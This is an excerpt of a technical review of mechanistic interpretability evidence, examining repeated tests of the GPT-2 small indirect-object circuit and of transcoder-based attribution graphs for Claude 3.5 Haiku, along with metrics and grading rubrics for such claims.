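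## A circuit claim under repeated checking: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Barbedienne and colleagues wanted engineers to find out how much a model matters by replacing it with a cruder one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do much the same with parts of a neural network, and use the results to support claims about how the network works. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed to have found the circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses to complete one kind of sentence. GPT-2 small is far behind current models, but the claim makes a good historical case because so many groups have tested it.

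Indirect object identification uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives every possible next word a score called a logit. Across 100,000 sentences, it scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The two logits differed by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

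The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another, while MLP layers process each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position, and add their output to it. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the 144 heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

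| Class of head | Number | Claimed function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
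| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name that the name movers favour |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching. The researchers ran the network on a normal sentence, but along one chosen route they substituted activations from a version with three unrelated names, then measured how far the logit difference fell. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because, unexpectedly, backup heads took over. A researcher who had started with that experiment might have concluded that the name movers did nothing.

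### The original tests

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside it by mean ablation, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which one. They left the MLP layers intact. If F is the average logit difference, M the full network and C the circuit, the first test, faithfulness, asks whether

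|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. It was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the network's performance.

A network might contain two parallel circuits for the same job, and either one alone would look faithful. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full network, and asks whether

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small for every K. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the team picked heads one at a time to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, as large as 87 per cent of the network's original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence.) Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the authors could not say what they had in common.

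Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each head, "Interpretability in the Wild" identifies a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head changes the circuit's performance after K has been removed. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name mover heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher relying on faithfulness alone would have preferred it. Knocking out random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, but when the sets were chosen to widen the gap, the two circuits did about equally badly.

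The team then used the circuit to make a prediction. If the network relies on detecting duplicated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, though the team concedes that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

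They also reported what they did not understand, including what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. The network could still do the task when any single MLP layer other than the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together. The 87 per cent therefore measures how well the chosen heads work with every MLP layer in place.

### How the score depends on the knockout

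Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed how it was tested. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its edges, the connections between components, but tested it by knocking out whole heads. Cutting edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. This result is awkward because cutting edges matches the original claim better than knocking out heads does.

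Replacing activations with those from a single sentence with unrelated names lowered the score compared with using an average, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Knocking out heads at every position in the text, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.

The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100 per cent. Dividing the circuit's difference by the network's for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

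The invented circuit scores 100 per cent without matching the network on either sentence. The real circuit had a similar problem, as its scores varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. An average is also a poor guide to mistakes. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary sentences, so a circuit could pick the right name in all the sentences the network gets wrong and its faithfulness would hardly change. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published circuit as a case study in whether circuits explain a model's errors. Its search for better versions penalises those that agree less often with the network's correct answers, so that a candidate cannot gain just by making more mistakes.

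Miller and colleagues think that the right ablation method depends on the purpose. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the heads that supply this information to pass this test. Mean ablation leaves that information in place and tests only the choice between names. The figure "87 per cent faithful" therefore means little without the ablation method, which is part of the claim much as the context of use is part of an engineering assessment.

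### Tests against chance

A score of 87 per cent also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random sentence, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to outperform each other.
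- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full network's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three. About 20 per cent of its edges could go with little effect on faithfulness.

This need not contradict the original minimality result, because the two tests measure different things. A backup head passes the 2022 test because it matters once the name movers are removed. Shi and colleagues removed edges while the rest of the circuit was in place, when a backup contributes little. Whether backups belong in the circuit depends on whether it should describe only what the network normally does or also what it would do when damaged.

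Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's edges, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The damage test was flawed, though, because removing the circuit alone did more harm than removing the whole network. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from altered sentences, but not when they set them to zero. They concluded that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

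### Networks with a known mechanism

An ideal test that every circuit fails would be useless, so Shi and colleagues needed at least one network whose circuit they already knew. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, produces such networks by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. One of its programs reverses a sequence, and another calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The circuits for both programs passed all three ideal tests.

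Testing a tool on a compiled network is the nearest counterpart in interpretability to code verification on a straight beam. It checks the researcher's tools, not any particular claim about GPT-2. Coverage is also a concern, because a compiled network is unlikely to contain backup heads or heads that push against the right answer, so a tool that works on it may still fail on a trained network.

Even when the program a network runs is known, the correct circuit depends on how edges are ablated. In the network that calculates proportions, one edge carries only each character's position to a later attention head. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping in activations from another input changes nothing, and a researcher can leave the edge out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions, and the calculation fails. An earlier study compared three automatic circuit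 finders that relied on swapping with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and they appeared to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the finders to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit that swapping requires. Each finder recovered it perfectly.

### Misleading directions

A head can carry several signals at once, so researchers also look for a single direction in the activations that carries one of them. They patch only that direction, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, with a network of three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is

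0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the signal, because the output does not depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the values for x = 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been x = 5. The change in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, has activated h₂.

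Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads are supposed to send the name movers a signal showing whether the subject came first or second in the opening clause. Using an optimisation method called distributed alignment search, they found a direction carrying this signal in both the layer 8 MLP, which has little role in the published circuit, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far patching reduced the logit difference. At 100 per cent the average difference is zero, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The "unused part" is the part of the direction that the next components cannot read.

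| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, the direction has a large effect but replacing the whole layer has almost none, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. In the residual stream, the three results roughly agree, and the S-inhibition heads write to the direction there, as the circuit predicts. Their study is both a warning about a method and independent support for this part of the 2022 claim.

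Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the small network, would also fail the check in the table's last row. With its unused part removed, h₃ gives an output of only 1.8 when patched from 5 into 1. They add that patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that, because several components share this signal, a shift of nearly half the logit difference is important even if few answers change.

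Wu and colleagues are right about the last row, but their counterexample does not affect the first. Replacing all of h₁, h₂ and h₃ changes the small network's output, whereas replacing the whole MLP layer did not push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP layer random weights, which can't contain anything the network learned. A successful patch therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but researchers need other evidence that the network normally uses it.

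### Changed prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to sentences that repeat both names. The claimed algorithm cannot produce an answer for these sentences, because it discards every repeated name and has none left to output. The researchers tested the network and the unmodified circuit on 200 prompts of each type.

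| Prompts | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The network performed worse as the prompts got harder, but the circuit's performance barely dropped. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout procedure. The published circuit connects the duplicate token heads to the second "John" but to no other name, because no other name repeats in the original prompts. The knockout therefore removes these heads' signal that "Mary" is also a duplicate and leaves only the signal for "John", so the test itself gives the circuit the answer. The original prompts could not have revealed this problem.

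The team then restored the missing connections. Adding 10 edges to the original 110 brought the ratio to 0.77 when "Mary" appeared twice, and adding 20 brought it to 0.79 when the name appeared three times. No new heads were needed, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the 26 heads, but not for the three-step algorithm. When both names are repeated, the network has to suppress one of them, and which one seems to depend partly on an early head that favours whichever name came first. The algorithm does not include this head's role. The team also chose the new edges to fit these prompts, so the scores are closer to calibration than to validation.

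### Rival circuits and results from 2025 and 2026

None of these tests rules out a different explanation that fits equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable, meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation. In one common approach, researchers propose an algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like its variables. They change those activations and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. They usually test only a few hand-picked algorithms of the vast number possible, so a high score shows that a candidate fits but not that it fits better than the untested ones.

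*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads that scores at least 0.9 on a measure of sufficiency for the task. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads are enough, while no single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. This does not refute the 26-head circuit, which is also meant to include the heads that supply the signal, the backups and the heads that work against the correct answer. The size of the smallest set depends on the threshold, and at 0.95 it rises to four heads, at least among the 14 candidates in the search. Five other copies of the network, which Stanford researchers trained with one recipe from different random starting points, need only two or three heads at that threshold. A list of heads may therefore describe one trained copy rather than how such networks do the task in general.

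A coarser description may carry over better. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six language models, including GPT-2 small and much larger ones. In each, it identifies a small set of directions, called a core, that can reverse the model's answer. The models differ in where the information sits. In GPT-2 small, removing the core at the second mention of the subject alone reduces the choice between names almost to chance. The other five keep much of their ability unless the core at the end of the prompt is also removed. These findings are compatible with those on the retrained copies, since different heads could write the same kind of signal.

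Researchers are also rechecking the backup heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests whether networks really repair themselves after a knockout, or only seem to because some components act as counterweights. If a head pushes against the name movers in proportion to their output, removing them also removes the opposition, so performance drops by less than the name movers contributed. To distinguish the two explanations, the experiment alters the output of two name movers in seven steps, from a slight weakening to a strong reversal, using 300 pairs of prompts at each step. A counterweight should respond smoothly from the first step, whereas a true backup should do little until the name movers fail.

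Other researchers have moved from single cases to shared benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presents a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The best were attribution methods, which estimate each component's importance, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to switch off. The other track covers methods for finding variables inside activations, including sparse autoencoders, which the next section discusses.

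*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. The benchmark scores a circuit finder by the faithfulness of its circuits across a range of sizes, so entrants can't gain by reporting only their best size. The score still depends on the choice of ablation. Entrants did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects, which suggests that a single run of a circuit finder can be unreliable. Some researchers now treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a variance analysis of one finder, EAP-IG. On that view, a published circuit should come with a measure of how much it would change if researchers repeated the search on other prompts.

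The circuit is now so well known that it is also less useful for testing AI agents that look for circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the published circuit, including its main classes of heads and some of their positions. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An agent that reports these heads may have memorized them, so a blind test now needs an unpublished circuit.

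## A surrogate claim: replacement models and sparse autoencoders

Unlike a circuit, which consists of a network's own parts, a surrogate consists of new parts trained to imitate them, and it can reach the right output by a different route. The main example is from 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, used surrogates to trace how one of its production models reached particular answers.

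Researchers build these surrogates because single neurons are hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

### How activations become features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations x at one point in the original network into a much longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from h. Each entry in h is a feature. (Researchers use the word both for the entry and for the property of the text that it seems to detect.) The standard equations, as given in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), are

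h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the values of W and b. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the feature values.

In an invented example, x is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could represent x as 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or as 5 units of the third. Both descriptions are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly understate that feature, because the total is 0.4975 at 4.95 units and 0.5 at 5. The formula has no term for what a feature means or for what the original network does with x.

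An SAE describes a state of the network but not the calculation that produces the next state. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output from a sparse list of features, so it can take the layer's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer n is

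ŷₙ = W₁→ₙa₁ + W₂→ₙa₂ + … + Wₙ→ₙaₙ,

where aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k.

The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word). Its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

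### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by swapping every MLP layer for the transcoder's prediction and leaving the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases.

The team measured that figure on random passages from a public dataset, keeping only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Dropping the easy tokens makes the test harder, but dropping the original model's mistakes may make it easier, so the match on ordinary text could be quite different. The figure also doesn't apply to Haiku, the subject of the best-known case studies, where the reconstruction error was nearly twice as large.

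A surrogate that is wrong half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer, so the team built a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They added error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads from, and the factors that rescale activations, using their values from the original network.

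The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only by construction. The bracket's designers could do the same by adding 8 MPa to their prediction at 500 newtons. Their model would match the rig exactly at that load, but they would know no more than before about how the bracket behaves at 700 newtons.

With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. An earlier feature with activation a, connected to a later one by weight w, contributes a × w. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. A raw graph can have millions of arrows, so the team removes the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

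Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step about the state on this prompt, because the test changed the original network and not just the surrogate.

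The graphs gave the team "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published case studies come from that quarter. In a study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half. They could not tell whether Haiku plans only some of its rhymes or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words.

### What the graphs leave out

Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so an explanation traced back to one stops there. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

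They measure the problem with two scores. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly features or tokens. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. Suppose a chain has three steps, and each step gets 80 per cent of its input from the step before and 20 per cent from error terms. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is only

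0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

One of the team's example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph of the same prompt built with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost equal, so they don't show how much less of the second graph leads back to the prompt.

Cross-layer transcoders do better partly because they shorten the paths. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original network works if that network builds up the signal layer by layer.

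Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different gap: the graphs don't explain steps that depend on attention. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features active on option B but didn't show how Haiku had identified the right year, because that step depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

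### Tests on the original network

A graph describes the surrogate, so every arrow is a hypothesis about the original model. To test the arrows systematically, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in turn and measured how much the later features changed. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically.

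This is encouraging, but some of the agreement is automatic. As long as the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost entirely from the arithmetic used to draw the arrow, so only the indirect effects further along can really prove the graph wrong. In the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues also tended to choose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. In their favour, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, and gave most weight to changes in the network's final output.

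A stricter test is to make the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

The largest transcoders matched the original model's outputs best, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the response and clearly worse on its size. A developer who judged transcoders only by how often they gave the right token would have chosen the largest ones, so output agreement is a poor substitute for evidence about mechanism.

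### Familiar inputs and new ones

Earlier work had found that surrogates can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on controlled tasks, including sequences of balanced brackets and code completion. They simplified the networks' internal representations, for instance by reducing the number of dimensions or clustering similar activations. They then compared each simplified version with its original on data like the training data and on inputs that required applying a rule in a new way.

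The simplified versions were consistently more faithful to the original network on familiar data than on new inputs. On the new inputs, they sometimes failed where the original succeeded and sometimes did better than the original. The second error may be more dangerous, because a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had learned a general rule.

The results come from small networks and surrogates simpler than transcoders, so they don't show how often a transcoder would fail. But Ameisen and colleagues accept the underlying argument, writing that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and go wrong on other data. They hope that broad training data and a separate target for each layer reduce the risk. No physical law constrains a transcoder outside the range of its data, so it resembles the purely empirical curves that Oberkampf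 and colleagues warned against extrapolating.

### Automated scores and random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model do it. SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, includes a score based on such labels. A judge model writes a description of a feature from example texts, then predicts which of a new set of texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

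*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly selected text fragments than on a mixture that included the fragments with the strongest activations. The SAE features beat the baselines in both cases.

A high score might also have little to do with what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained networks with four altered versions:

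- all weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token
- the random weights each network had before its training began
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received new random numbers each time it appeared

For 100 features from each SAE, a judge model wrote a description and then decided whether tokens marked in texts fitted the feature. In many settings, the networks with random weights scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control was near chance. Standard reconstruction measures also looked similar. However, random versions of the smallest networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

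In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word Tuesday" can accurately describe such a feature and earn a high score. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve patterns already in the text, which an SAE then describes correctly. The score measures how well words describe when a feature is active, so it can't show that training produced the feature or that the network uses it. Makelov and colleagues had learned something similar about patching by using a layer with random weights.

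More specific tests can distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from the trained networks. Researchers can also test the features on a downstream task, such as detecting harmful requests or steering the network's output by amplifying a feature. Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance on downstream classification and steering among the known limitations of SAEs. Poor performance on a task is a strong reason not to rely on the features for it, even if their descriptions score well. It doesn't prove that the features are meaningless, since the SAE may lack the one feature the task needs.

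Researchers still use automated scores as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) presents a language model designed to have few active neurons. Its neurons score 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction error and 0.667 for one of the same width, where chance is 0.5. These comparisons support the claim that sparsity, rather than width, makes the neurons easier to describe. A sparse network with random weights would be a useful additional baseline because it would show how much of the 0.866 depends on training.

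People mislabel features too. Addition of two numbers below 100 is one of the few subjects where researchers can check a feature on every possible input, 10,000 in all. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous errors in the labels they had given after reading text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9.

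### Replications

Several groups have rebuilt the method. In May 2025 Anthropic released software for drawing the graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). That August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed the early results in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Graphs of Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, again showed Texas features between Dallas and Austin, along with the shortcut. The replications are valuable because they used separate code and different networks, but the review was not independent of the method's inventors.

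The joint review also reports that error terms often blocked the important paths, as they had in Anthropic's work, and that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of digits. The lookup table may be partly an artifact of the transcoder, whose training rewards sparse features but not preserving geometry.

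Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests a replacement model against an existing explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the starting date and promote those after it. Goodfire's replacement model reached 59 per cent token accuracy, and its transcoder learned features that promote later years.

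The features only partly matched the known mechanism. One leading feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Others worked only for a narrow range of starting years, and one promoted small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and acknowledges that several prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit. The known mechanism is also only a partial account, so a difference between it and the circuit doesn't show which is wrong.

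### Surrogate fidelity in 2026

Newer work has extended replacement models to more kinds of network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests them on an image classifier, and *DifFRACT* (2026) tests them on an image generator. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses them to study how language models of four sizes handle memory tasks.

| Source | Original network | Test | Result |
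|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer language model | Filtered tokens from varied text | Same top token in 50% of cases |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | Language model with 0.6 billion parameters | 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks | Same top token in 98.7% of cases |
| *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* | Image classifier | Late layers replaced, then all layers and positions | Close to the original at first, then worse |
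| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator | All 32 MLPs replaced, 512 prompts | Composition preserved, fine details changed |

The 98.7 per cent comes from a small network and a narrow set of prompts, whereas the 50 per cent comes from varied text with the easiest tokens excluded. The difference therefore does not show that surrogates have become twice as good since 2025.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* also draws too strong a conclusion from this figure. It found no circuit for extracting information in its smallest network, and treats the close match as ruling out a fault in the surrogate. The match makes a gross fault unlikely, but a surrogate can produce the same token by a different mechanism, so the network could still contain a circuit that is missing from the graph. Interventions on the original network would be better evidence.

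Independent checks are at least becoming easier to run. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on one machine with eight processors. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2. Those scores measure how much of the surrogate's graph avoids error terms, and don't test whether the original would respond to an intervention as the graph predicts. In the joint review of 2025, extra training brought a replacement model's outputs closer to the original's without improving its replacement score, which is another reason to keep the measures separate.

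Anthropic has also tried a different kind of tool, the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages each activation's causal effect on later outputs over many contexts to find concepts that a network is ready to express. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who developed the lens, argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that language models have something like the brain's "global workspace", a small set of contents available for report and reasoning.

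The figures for replacement models have no direct counterpart here, because a lens reads the network's activations and doesn't replace any of its layers. A comparable check would test whether the averaged effects predict what happens when researchers change an activation in a single context, especially one unlike those included in the average.

The company also invited outside experts to comment. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that they include the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired much of the work. They are well placed to judge the comparison with that theory, but researchers who can rerun the experiments should judge whether the lens identifies the right activations.

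## A maturity rubric for interpretability claims

Researchers have tested both the circuit in GPT-2 small and the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku many times, but with different measures, so it is hard to tell which has more support. Since 2025, several groups have proposed shared ways to grade or report such evidence.

### Existing proposals

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes its criteria from the philosophy of science. It begins with two teams that studied the same network on the same task and published incompatible explanations. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a third team later found that both explanations were partly right, but that the two teams' methods made them impossible to compare.

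Ayonrinde and Jaburi list qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and define up to three grades for each. One quality is fruitfulness, which means success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was made. The top grade requires new predictions that hold even on test data chosen to be difficult. The middle grade requires success only on new data from the same source, and the lowest goes to methods that check explanations only against existing data.

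Another quality is being hard to vary, which they define with the formula

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Suppose an explanation has a log probability of −10 and a complexity of 20, so it scores −30. Its authors patch it to cover an awkward case, which improves the fit to −8 but raises the complexity to 25, and the score falls to −33. If every small change lowers the score, the explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity, so two people could calculate different scores for the same circuit.

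They grade whole methods, not individual claims. Circuit analysis gets the top grade for accuracy and the lowest for fruitfulness, yet Wang and colleagues had used their circuit to predict which extra sentences would make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. A method's grade therefore gives little indication of how far to trust a particular circuit.

Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They illustrate the idea with a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation gives evidence for each item on a checklist. A toy account of the indirect-object circuit passed eight of the ten items, including one for claiming to have found a small circuit. It failed the items on repeating the work with other random seeds and on exploring ties when removing components.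 The tool checks only what the text reports, so a confident write-up of weak experiments could do well. Lan and colleagues say the checklist is not exhaustive and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

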